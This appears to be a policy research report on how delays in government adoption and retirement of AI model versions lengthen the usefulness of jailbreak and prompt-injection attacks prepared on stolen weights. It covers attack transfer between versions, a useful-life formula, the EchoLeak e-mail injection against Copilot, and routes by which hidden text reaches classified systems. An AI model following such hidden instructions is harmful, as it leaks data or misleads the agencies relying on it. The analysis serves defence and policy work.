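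The study's 60.9% is probably too high for a frontier upgrade. Both models in every pair had the same safety training, while a real successor usually has newer training that accounts for recent attacks. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels reduced the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Models with the same base still had more similar weaknesses by the human labels, so the ranking of the updates is more reliable than the percentages.

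Angell and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion weights and found a tighter link between similarity and transfer among those with at least 14 billion. This is modest evidence that similarity still matters in larger models. It doesn't show how similar two successive frontier models are, and outsiders can't check without the weights.

A model's jailbreak failures may also show whether a developer has replaced the base. Chang and colleagues used a model's failures on 50 random jailbreak prompts to identify its base model from 75 candidates, and were right 98% of the time. They showed this only for small models with the same kind of safety training. If the method works on commercial models, an agency could test whether an "upgrade" is the old base with new training and, if it is, be more wary of attacks built on the old version.

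The Gemini comparison deserves more weight than any of the small-model results for hidden instructions on commercial models, although it covers only one pair of versions. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was a little over a third of its predecessor's. The drop could easily be larger or smaller for another developer's update.

### Government-tuned variants

The model in a government office may differ from the public model with the same name even before any update. But Microsoft's dated version names suggest that its government and commercial clouds run the same weights. If so, an attack prepared on a stolen copy of the public model should work on the model in both clouds, apart from the filters. It is harder to judge whether products made specially for government share the public model's weights.

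OpenAI describes ChatGPT Mil as a custom version of ChatGPT, and a Pentagon press release quoted by Fortune (2026) called it "tailored to warfighter needs". According to Nextgov/FCW, it has additional security functions. It is unclear from these descriptions whether OpenAI retrained the model. "Custom" might only mean different instructions, filters and connections around the ordinary GPT-5.4 weights. In that case, a stolen copy of GPT-5.4 would still match the model used in ChatGPT Mil.

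Claude Gov is more likely to have different weights. Anthropic announced it in June 2025 as a set of custom models for US national security customers, and said that they refuse less often when working with classified material. That change suggests further training. If Anthropic started from the base model of a public Claude version, an attack prepared on that public version would have to work on changed weights, as it would after an ordinary retraining, and some attacks would fail even before the government installed an update.

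Fewer refusals could make a jailbreak easier or unnecessary for a legitimate user with bad intentions. They don't necessarily make the model more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a document, because that depends on whether it can distinguish its user's wishes from the document's text. A developer could reduce refusals and strengthen the defense against hidden instructions in the same round of training.

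Differences in how a cloud provider stores the weights matter less. Providers sometimes compress the weights to save memory, so the deployed copy may not match the stolen file. Tan and colleagues tested their most transferable attack on retrained models in two compressed formats, and its success rate changed by at most six percentage points.

An agency can also create a mismatch by training V further on its own documents. This would probably break many attacks that a thief had prepared on the public version without expecting any change. But it would be a poor defense to rely on. Tan and colleagues tested something close to it, and the attack they designed to survive retraining still worked most of the time on every model they tried.

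## How much useful life does the delay add to an attack?

An attacker has less time to use an attack on version V if a government office receives V late, and more time if the office drops it late. If the two delays are equal, an attacker who was ready when V was released gains no time, but one who was ready later does.

### The formula

Suppose the public runs V from day p0 to day p1. Government receives V after an adoption lag of L days and keeps it for a retirement delay of R days after the public drops it, so government runs V from day p0 + L to day p1 + R. An attack becomes ready on day a. It can do no harm before it is ready or before V is in service, so its useful life starts on the later of those two days and lasts until V leaves service:

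*Public useful life* = p1 − max(a, p0)

*Government useful life* = (p1 + R) − max(a, p0 + L)

Here "max" means the later of the two days, and a negative result counts as zero. Subtracting the public figure from the government figure gives the days that the delay adds. If V reaches government before the public drops it, there are four cases:

| When the attack is ready | Days added in government |
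|---|---|
| By V's public release | R − L |
| After the public release, before V reaches government | R minus the days left until V arrives |
| After V reaches government, before the public drops V | R |
| After the public drops V | All the days V has left in government |

An attacker who is ready by the public release gains time only if government's delay in retiring model version V (R) is longer than its delay in getting it (L). If the two delays are equal, the attack window moves later but stays the same length. If government gets V late and retires it on the same day as everyone else, the attacker loses L days.

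If an attacker finishes the attack after V has reached government, V's late arrival takes no useful time away, and its late retirement adds all R days. An attacker who finishes after p1 would have had no target without the delay.

Phone security has a parallel to this last case. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) reviewed attacks from 2022 on flaws that had no fix when attackers first used them. On Android, some fixes took so long to reach users that attackers could exploit publicly known flaws as if no fix existed. Any attacker can try a publicly known flaw, but V's retirement reveals nothing about a secret attack, so only someone who has the stolen weights or has bought the attack benefits from the late retirement.

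### A worked example with 180 days of public service

In this example, the public runs V from day 0 to day 180, and R equals L. The table sets L to either the 42 days that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took to reach AWS GovCloud or the 517 days that GPT-4 waited for FedRAMP High. Government then runs V from day 42 to day 222 in the first case and from day 517 to day 697 in the second.

| Attack ready | Public days | Government days, L = R = 42 | Government days, L = R = 517 |
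|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Day 20 | 160 | 180 | 180 |
| Day 90 | 90 | 132 | 180 |
| Day 200 | 0 | 22 | 180 |
| Day 600 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The 517-day column is an extreme case. In it, government installs V 337 days after the public stopped using it, which a provider would be very unlikely to allow. GPT-4 also stayed in public service far longer than 180 days. An attacker who was ready on day 0 would have to keep the attack secret and working for 17 months before government ran V.

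The 180-day service period is also an assumption. On Microsoft's commercial schedule, OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 have version dates 28 to 98 days apart. A customer who always moved to the newest one would have used each for about 65 days on average. With 65 days of public service and 42-day government delays, an attack ready on day 50 would be useful for 15 days against the public service and 57 days against the government service. The delay adds 42 days in both this example and the table, but here the attack lasts almost four times as long in government as in public service, while the table's day-90 attack lasts about one and a half times as long.

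### Why the two delays may differ

If an office always runs the newest version in its cloud, it drops V when the successor arrives there. R is then the successor's adoption lag plus any days the office spends on testing and review. An attacker who was ready at V's release gains time only if R is longer than V's lag, so falling lags work against attackers who prepare early. For example, if V took 90 days to reach government and the office switches 42 days after the successor's public release, a 180-day public window becomes a 132-day government window.

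The office's delay in switching to the successor can matter more than the government cloud's delay in offering it. If the successor reaches the government cloud on its release day but the office takes 60 days to switch, R is 60.

### Skipped versions

R can be much longer than L when a government cloud skips a version, as GovCloud did with Sonnet 4.6. Public customers who wanted the newest Sonnet model used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 141 days. AWS brought Sonnet 4.5 to GovCloud on November 10, 2025. A government office that ran it from then until Opus 4.8 arrived on June 30 used it for 232 days. L was 42 days and R was 133 days, so even an attack that was ready on release day stayed useful for 91 more days against that office than against public customers. If Sonnet 4.6 had also reached GovCloud in 42 days, the delay would have added no useful life to that attack.

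An attack prepared on a version that GovCloud skipped has no useful life there unless it also works on a version GovCloud offers. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, GovCloud in November 2026 also lacked Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Fable 5, all of which the commercial regions still offered.

In an earlier case, the wait for approval shortened some agencies' exposure to an old model by 204 days. GovCloud received Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine days after the date of a revised version, and AWS's retirement table from May 2026 lists only the original there. GovCloud offered the original for 252 days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived on July 10, 2025. Public customers who kept up to date could have left the original before that period began. But an agency that needed FedRAMP High approval could use it only for the last 48 days, and may have spent the other 204 on an even older model.

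### Public customers who pin a version

Government has a much smaller retirement delay, or none, compared with a bank that pins its application to V. AWS's regional list gives April 8, 2027 as the last day for Sonnet 4.5 in both GovCloud and the commercial regions. A bank that stayed until then could use the model for 556 days, and an agency could use it for 514. An attack ready at release would therefore have 42 fewer days against the agency than against the bank. Among customers who upgrade as soon as they can, however, the attack had 91 more days in government.

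The GovCloud date is uncertain. AWS's separate retirement schedule omits GovCloud from its entry for Sonnet 4.5, and the regional list may repeat one date for every region. The regional list also gives July 30, 2026 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last day in Northern Virginia, where service had already ended on March 1. If AWS keeps Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud 42 days longer, until May 20, 2027, the attack's useful life would be the same against the bank and the agency.

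Azure Government may leave less room for pinning an older version than the commercial cloud. Microsoft typically offers only one version of a model at a time in its government clouds, apart from short overlaps. In April 2026, it listed one dated version of GPT-4o for Azure Government, while its commercial schedule still listed three in May. A business could have kept using weights that an agency in Azure Government had already had to give up.

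GPT-4.1 is the clearest exception, with an R of 365 days if Microsoft keeps to its published dates. An attack that became ready on December 1, 2026 would be too late for the standard model in the commercial cloud but would have 317 days left in Azure Government.

### Time to prepare

The adoption lag also gives a thief time to prepare. If someone steals the weights on V's release day and needs 90 days to build an attack, they miss half of V's 180 public days. With a 42-day lag, they also miss the first 48 days of government use. With a 517-day lag, the attack is ready 427 days before the government starts using V.

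The useful life in the table already includes this head start, so adding it would count it twice. The table leaves out any improvement in the attack. A thief with time to spare can try more variants on the stolen copy and keep only the most reliable. But someone who stole the finished weights well before the release could be ready on day 0 and would not need the lag.

The public release of the successor gives attackers another head start. Microsoft plans to offer a replacement model in its commercial cloud about 90 days before the old one retires, and in Azure Government about 30 days before. An attacker with a commercial account would have about 60 days to test V's attacks on the successor and adapt them before an agency could switch to it in Azure Government. The agency could use the same 60 days to test the successor if its test data is allowed to leave the government cloud.

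### When an attack still works on the successor

Useful life counts only the days when V is the target, so this measure overstates the gain from the delay if the attack also works on V's successor.

Let s be an attack's success rate on the successor divided by its success rate on V. An attack that works 50% of the time on V and 10% of the time on the successor has an s of 0.2. The attacker's gain is the number of days that government runs V while the public runs the successor, times (1 − s). This gain is measured in full-strength days, each equal to one day of the attack working as well as it does on V.

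| L and R | Attack ready | Days government runs V after the public has upgraded | Gain if s = 0.2 | Gain if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | Day 90 | 42 | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| 42 days | Day 200 | 22 | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| 517 days | Day 200 | 180 | 144 | 36 |

If s is 0.8, upgrading on time would have removed only a fifth of the danger, so a six-week delay adds little more than a week of useful life. During the 517-day delay, however, the public would have upgraded more than once. If the public changes versions every 180 days and each upgrade leaves 80% of the attack's remaining success, the gain is about 85 full-strength days instead of 36. A long delay can matter even for an attack that survives a single upgrade well.

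If the successor is more vulnerable to the attack than V, s is above 1 and the office is safer staying on V. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that resistance can rise or fall between versions, and by different amounts for different kinds of harm, and recommends new tests for every version. In *JailMeter*, small models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks better than large ones because they couldn't follow all the steps, so a more capable successor might follow an attack that was too complicated for V.

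The calculation also leaves out the model that government runs while it waits for V. If that model is V's less resistant predecessor, many attacks prepared on V may work on it too, just as attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on weaker models. The attacker would then lose less than L days to V's late arrival.

### Waiting for the right moment

Some days are better for an attack than others. Someone who wants to misdirect farm grants might wait until the agency is about to approve its largest payments, and a longer useful life makes it more likely that the attack will still work then.

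Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled this choice for attacks on ordinary software. They define an attack's *persistence* as the chance that it will still work in the next period if unused, and its *stealth* as the chance that it will still work after use. They expect persistence to be lower against targets that keep up with security updates. In one example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, a payoff loses 10% of its value with each year of waiting, and stealth is half of persistence. When persistence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack's value rises from 4.52 to 6.52, and the attacker's best strategy changes from striking at almost any stakes to waiting for a roll of at least three.

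The persistence of an attack on V would stay high until V retires, unless the provider adds a filter that blocks the attack. How far it falls after that retirement would depend on how well the attack transfers to V's replacement. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date when the model launches, so the attacker knows roughly when V will retire, though an office may switch earlier without telling anyone.

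Using the attack also risks exposing it, so the later days are worth less. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Suppose an attack on V lasted that long on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. If the attacker used it from day 90 in the 42-day example, the 42 extra government days would add about 29 expected days of use before discovery. The average duration for attacks on AI models could be very different.

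### Which inputs are measured

Only the adoption lags come directly from recorded dates, and these usually measure when a model became available, not when an agency began using it. The retirement delays come from published schedules, but many of the dates are plans, and agencies rarely disclose when they switch. Setting R equal to L is a simplification that fits some versions badly, such as Sonnet 4.5. The day an attack becomes ready is an assumption, because no public case involves an attack prepared on stolen frontier weights.

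The values of 0.2 and 0.8 for s are also assumptions, and experiments support almost any value between 0 and 1. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) compared attacks on an open Llama 3 model and on three versions given extra training to resist attacks. One attack fell from 70% success on the original to between 0% and 7% on the hardened versions, while another kept between 88% and 100%. A third, which always worked on the original, succeeded 77%, 6% and 2% of the time on the hardened versions, so its s depended almost entirely on how the model had been retrained.

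There is less evidence from commercial models. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but it did not systematically measure how often. The fall from 45% to 16% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro implies an s of about 0.36, although many of those attacks were first built for other models. At that value, the 42 extra days would be worth about 27 full-strength days.

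## Can an outsider reach a government or classified deployment?

Only cleared staff can question a model on a Top Secret network, but an outsider may still be able to attack it, because it also reads material that outsiders wrote. A closed network doesn't reliably keep hostile text out, though it does limit what an attack can send back. It also prevents the attacker from testing on the real system, which makes a stolen copy of the model more useful.

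### How hostile text gets in

Ordinary software can keep its instructions separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiting system. If an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it, even though the applicant has never had access to the system.

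The grants agency has to read farmers' letters, so it can't keep all outsiders' text away from its model. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with intercepted e-mails, captured documents and foreign news reports, which they copy onto classified networks for analysis. A foreign official who suspects an agency reads their mail could write a message meant for the agency's model. An air gap wouldn't stop the message, because the agency itself would copy it onto the classified network.

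The official couldn't be sure the model would ever read the message, though, because an agency may collect far more than its models process. An analyst may also translate the message first, which would destroy an attack that depends on an exact pattern of tokens, but a readable instruction could survive translation.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential files. The sender needed no account at the target organization, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the problem to two weaknesses. Copilot combined text from outside senders with the user's internal files in one prompt, and its answers could make the user's software contact an outside server automatically. When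 an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, instructions hidden in the e-mail could send internal data to the attacker.

Microsoft finished fixing the problem on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real organization.

EchoLeak is mixed evidence for the value of stolen weights. Much of the difficulty was getting past safeguards around the model, including a filter for hidden instructions and restrictions on outside links. A thief with a private copy of the model would still have had to get past them. The researchers also seem to have succeeded without the weights, presumably by testing on their own Copilot account.

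The fix apparently changed the software around the model, so it would protect older versions of the model too. A provider that runs a separate copy of an assistant in a government cloud has to install such a fix there as well.

Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to security controls in the NIST catalog that FedRAMP's Rev5 track uses. These include giving software as few privileges as possible and restricting where data can flow. If the controls work, a model that follows hidden instructions may have no way to send the data out. A FedRAMP assessment can therefore help against this attack even though nobody tests how the model responds to the instructions.

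### Official advice on hidden instructions

David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix prompt injection. He recommends treating a model as a deputy that anyone can confuse, and limiting what it can do. In one version of this advice, a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. The grants agency's model would have no more access to payment records while reading a farmer's letter than the farmer has. He also warns against relying on lists of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

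On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers *agents*, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision. In the text the Australian Signals Directorate published, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access.

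One of their examples resembles the grants agency's situation. An organization lets a purchasing agent use its e-mail, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

The Pentagon has moved quickly in the other direction, although the NSA is part of it. By June 2026, its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). Many of these agents may only do simple tasks such as filling in travel forms, but the platform handles sensitive unclassified information, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice.

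### Access in four settings

| Setting | Who can type to the model | Outside material it reads | Tools | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency chatbot | Anyone | Mainly the users' own questions | Usually a search of official guidance | Automated monitoring and staff |
| Internal assistant on an unclassified network | Agency staff | E-mails, letters and shared files | Mail and file search, and sometimes the power to send or approve | The agency's security staff, and often the provider |
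| GenAI.mil (IL5) | Defense personnel and contractors | Uploaded files and web pages | Agents that carry out several steps | Mostly not public |
| Air-gapped Secret or Top Secret system | Cleared staff | Collected intelligence and files from other networks | Mostly not public, but they include analysis and targeting systems | Cleared staff; the details are not public |

**Public chatbots.** GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses official guidance to answer questions, according to DSIT, the UK's technology department. Outsiders can't edit that guidance, so they would mainly have to attack the chatbot through the questions they type. A successful jailbreak would mostly give the person who attempted it an embarrassing or harmful answer. A jailbreak would be more serious if the chatbot could look up other people's records.

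The chatbot's developers also tested it with the UK's AI Security Institute and set up live monitoring that flags possible problems for people to review, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes how the system uses additional language model calls to check users' questions for jailbreaks and the chatbot's answers for forbidden content.

Some public chatbots have no authorization delay. In February 2026, GovExec's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reported that realfood.gov, a US government site about diet, was sending visitors to the public version of Grok. Grok's developer can update that version for everyone at once, so the government link wouldn't keep an old version in service.

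Hidden instructions can most easily do real damage through internal staff assistants, because these assistants combine outsiders' mail with internal files. They are also common. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* lists summarizing documents and answering e-mails among the uses. The US Air Force had its own assistant, NIPRGPT, which could retrieve documents to help answer questions. It had an authority to operate by July 2025, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025).

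An attacker could try to steal files, as in EchoLeak, or to distort what the staff read. Agencies are probably better at noticing theft. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2025 the acting head of CISA uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT and set off several automated security warnings. Such warnings are triggered by data leaving the network. If a hidden instruction made the grants agency's model describe an ineligible farm as eligible, no data would leave, so no warning would go off.

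Only people with a military access card who are on the Pentagon's unclassified network can log in to GenAI.mil, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon’s New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025). That still leaves many users whom an attacker might reach. An official told a conference that about 500,000 of the platform's 1.7 million users seem to use AI nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026).

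Outside text can reach the platform. The Department of War advertises that its edition of Gemini uses Google Search to support its answers, and one official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was good for "scraping certain sources". An attacker could therefore try to reach the model by publishing a web page on a subject defense staff are likely to look up. Users can also upload files they received from outside.

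Accounts conflict on what the model can do after it has read them. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes agents that carry out several steps, draw on various data sources and work for whole teams. But in September 2026, an official complained to Vincent that they could not build agents or have GenAI.mil in their inbox. The official may have meant agents that can act in other software. If so, a hostile e-mail reaches the model only when someone copies or uploads it, and the likely result is a misleading memo or financial analysis that a person would still have to act on. An agent shared by a team could repeat the error for everyone who uses it.

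The attacker also has to guess which model will process the text. Staff can choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so an attack prepared on a stolen copy of GPT-5.4 would have to transfer to Gemini if a staff member used that instead.

Authorization can also delay a defense. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* listed web search as approved at both FedRAMP High and IL4. Model Armor, which screens a model's inputs and outputs, was approved only at FedRAMP High, and Google gave IL4 customers instructions for turning it off. An IL4 customer could therefore let the model read web pages before Model Armor was approved at that level. This gap would help an attacker even if the customer ran the newest version of Gemini. Google's list doesn't cover IL5, so GenAI.mil may be different.

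**Secret and Top Secret systems.** About five months after GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that would deploy AI at IL6 and "IL7", apparently a label for networks above Secret. The AI was meant to combine data and help commanders make decisions, among other purposes. In September, the official quoted by Harper expected these models to be used more widely on the Secret and Top Secret networks and to expand into special access programs, which restrict information even among cleared staff.

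An attacker outside an air-gapped network can't expect to receive files stolen from it. The more realistic aim is to mislead the people inside, for example by making a model leave a troop movement out of a summary or treat a false report as reliable. An analyst who also reads the original may catch the error. The danger grows when the model processes more material than analysts can check, and handling that volume is a large part of the reason for using a model.

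A misled model might sometimes help secrets leave by an approved route. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is starting a pilot program in which AI will help manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. If such a system gave a document too low a classification and nobody corrected it, staff could move the document to a less protected network themselves. This risk is hypothetical, and human review could prevent it.

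An insider who can prompt a military model may not need a jailbreak. After a lawsuit over public records, Biddle (2026) revealed in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

### When a private copy is worth most

An attacker who can't see the results may not know whether the model read the hostile text, whether it refused, or whether an analyst noticed. They can't learn from a failed attempt, and each attempt leaves evidence that defenders could find. David C advises organizations to log a model's failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and may reveal themselves while doing so. Someone with the weights can do much of this refining in private.

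A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose an attack written without any testing works 5% of the time. Testing on a stolen copy produces one that works 60% of the time there, but only 30% of the time on the real system because of its unfamiliar filters and instructions. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chances of at least one success are:

| Attempts before someone notices | Without testing | With a stolen copy |
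|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The success rates are invented, and repeated attempts on one system probably aren't independent. Still, the stolen copy helps a lot when the attacker gets only a few attempts, as on a classified network. It adds little against a public chatbot that allows a hundred attempts, where the attacker could also learn from each answer.

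While V is in public service, anyone with a commercial account can test attacks on it, at the risk that the provider notices. Once V is retired from public service but still runs in government, a stolen copy may be the only way to test attacks on it. A late retirement in government therefore makes the theft more valuable and gives attackers more time. If a model has special government weights that the public never gets, a stolen copy may be the only way to test attacks from the start, but the thief must have stolen those weights.

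The advantage is limited because a thief who has never seen the real system may not know how it converts documents into text, which other documents it puts beside them, or which model it uses. Users of the military's Maven system have recently tried both ChatGPT and Grok, according to Vincent. In EchoLeak, the system around the model was most of the obstacle. On an air-gapped network, that system is also the hardest part to learn about, so the calculation may still overestimate the attacker's chances even after halving the success rate.

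A closed network probably hinders data theft more than a private copy of the model helps it, since even a perfect attack needs a way to send the data out. An attack meant to mislead staff doesn't need to send anything back, so one tested well on a private copy could succeed without the attacker ever finding out.

### Known attempts against government systems

The best public count comes from GOV.UK Chat, whose safeguards blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts that users made during two pilots, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). This is encouraging, but the count can include only attempts that the team recognized, and many may have come from curious members of the public. These users were also trying to get bad answers themselves, so the result is poor evidence about whether the safeguards would stop instructions hidden in someone else's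 documents.

People also experimented with the realfood.gov chatbot, and they didn't need stolen weights to do it. Futurism's *Veggie Tales* treated the results as an embarrassment for the administration, and the site stopped mentioning Grok by name after reporters asked about it.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that attackers are already testing hidden instructions to steal information and gain access to systems, and describes them as a growing threat to US state and local governments. Marine Corps Times reported that Microsoft's annual security report described AI systems as "high-value targets". TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reports that when GenAI.mil opened, experts warned that hidden instructions could help spies if accounts or workstations were compromised.

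None of these sources describes a successful attack of this kind on GenAI.mil or a classified model. An agency would have good reasons to keep such an attack secret, and might never notice one whose only effect was a misleading summary.

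## What would shorten the exposure, and at what cost?

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to start deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A deadline like this shortens the time an attack on version V remains useful only if offices also stop using V, and Hegseth set no deadline for that. After a known theft, agencies could do more by dropping V early, switching to another company's model or adding filters. But they would first have to know about the theft, and California's and New York's laws require AI developers to report a theft of weights only if somebody dies or is injured.

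### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War's (2026) strategy memo directs its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a schedule with vendors for having the newest models "deployed within 30 days of public release". Meeting this target is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. This gives vendors a reason to hurry, but the memo sets no penalty for missing the target. It also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion, so a slow vendor could still win a contract.

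Hegseth also told officials to remove whatever slows authorizations, testing and certification. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Program managers must buy systems with parts that another company can replace without the main contractor's help. This last order may matter most in the long run, because an office can't change models quickly if its application works with only one.

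So far, the public record is poor. GPT-5.2 came closest to the 30-day target, reaching Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds in 35 days. But its 30-day deadline fell the day after Hegseth signed the memo, so the memo can hardly explain the speed. GPT-5.4 took about 180 days to reach GenAI.mil, which the memo lists among its seven priority projects. Google may have updated Gemini there faster, but the dates of its updates are not public.

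The target is also hard to reconcile with DISA's requirement of 30 days' notice before a significant change. If a new model counts as a significant change, the notice period takes up all the time the target allows unless the provider gives notice before the public release.

Meeting the target would hurt some attackers much more than others. The table below compares a 180-day lag, about how long GPT-5.4 took to reach GenAI.mil, with the 30-day target. In both scenarios, the public uses each version for 180 days, and an office always runs the newest version it has.

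| Attack on V ready | Useful days in government, 180-day lag | Useful days in government, 30-day lag | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Day 90 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Day 200 | 160 | 10 | 150 |

The target doesn't reduce the time available to an attacker who is ready on V's release day, because the office starts using V sooner as well as dropping it sooner. It works best against an attacker who steals the weights late or needs months to prepare.

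### Old versions that stay after the new one arrives

The reductions in exposure shown in the table disappear if the office keeps V running. The memo covers only the arrival of new models, so the Pentagon could meet its target every time and still leave V in service. On Azure Government, for example, Microsoft made GPT-5.6 available on September 9, 2026, but its published schedule keeps GPT-4.1 available until October 14, 2027. If Microsoft hasn't changed that date, an application pinned to GPT-4.1 can keep using it for 400 days after GPT-5.6 arrived.

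The memo could even keep a popular old version in use. Hegseth wants the department to decide which AI capabilities to drop mainly by how much people use them and how much they help the mission. If officials apply this to model versions, V stays as long as enough staff prefer it.

A retirement deadline would fix this. If V had to leave 30 days after its successor arrived, and the successor arrived within 30 days of its public release, no office could use V for more than 60 days after that release. But offices with applications built around V would have only a month to test the successor and correct whatever it broke, and any application that nobody maintains would stop working.

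Procurement officials have leaned towards longer overlaps between old and new models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a standard clause that GSA proposed for government AI contracts in June 2026. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, and to offer the successor alongside it for a minimum evaluation period. An agency needs such a period to compare the two models, but during it the grants agency could send incoming letters to the successor and keep V only for rerunning last year's forms, which a thief can no longer tamper with.

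### Replacing a model in an emergency

FedRAMP's rules on significant changes include an exception for emergencies and incidents. The provider can make even a transformative change first, as long as it notifies everyone affected, supplies the usual paperwork afterwards and completes an assessment once the incident is over. FedRAMP expects providers to have already described their emergency procedures in their certification package.

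How much time this saves depends on the replacement. If V's successor runs on the same computers, the change is normally adaptive and needs no advance notice anyway. If the quickest replacement is another company's model on outside servers, the change is probably transformative, and the exception saves the six-week notice period. But for a while, a model that nobody has assessed in that setting will read the agency's documents.

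The exception doesn't by itself waive DISA's 30-day notice for defense customers, and it doesn't make up for hardware that the government cloud lacks. FedRAMP can also order a provider under a corrective action plan to delay significant changes, which could keep V in service at the companies whose security worries FedRAMP most. Such a provider would need to show that the theft was an emergency.

Whether a theft of weights counts as an incident depends partly on where it happened. Federal law defines an incident, roughly, as an event that unlawfully endangers information or an information system, or that violates a law or security policy. A theft of V from the government cloud clearly fits that definition. A theft from the developer's research servers might not, because the agency's data would be untouched and the certified service would run as before. The provider could still argue that the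 theft puts agencies in imminent danger, or call it an emergency, a looser term. FedRAMP would have little reason to object that a provider had replaced a stolen model too quickly.

A bigger obstacle is that the cloud provider may not know about the theft. Amazon runs Anthropic's models in GovCloud, for example, so if someone stole the weights from Anthropic, Amazon might depend on Anthropic to tell it.

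### Who would have to report a theft

GSA's AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause is a policy GSA can still rescind or turn into a formal regulation, and that contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

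Under the clause, a contractor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But the clause mainly protects government data, and someone who copies V's weights from its developer takes no government data. The contractor must also report, within seven days, a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. A theft doesn't trigger this duty either, because it doesn't change how the model behaves.

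GSA's June draft had a more promising term. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from an association of companies that sell to the government, quotes it. The term would have required contractors to report any incident, as the federal law defines it, that affected a company handling government data within 72 hours. They would then have had to send daily updates until they resolved the incident, keep the evidence for at least 90 days and file a report with the cyber agency CISA.

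If GSA kept this term, it would cover a theft from a cloud provider that runs V for agencies. It would probably not cover a theft from a developer that only supplies V to that provider and never handles the agencies' data. Even in its final form, the clause requires contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that the draft didn't define an AI-specific incident, and asked GSA to add a definition. Its main concern was duplicate paperwork, since contractors already report to several offices under other rules. Still, a definition that included the theft of weights would close much of the gap. But most of the Coalition's members build on other companies' models and say they can't force a developer to disclose what happens on its servers, so the duty to disclose would have to bind the developer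 directly.

State laws bind developers, but they set a very high threshold for reporting stolen weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or faster if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

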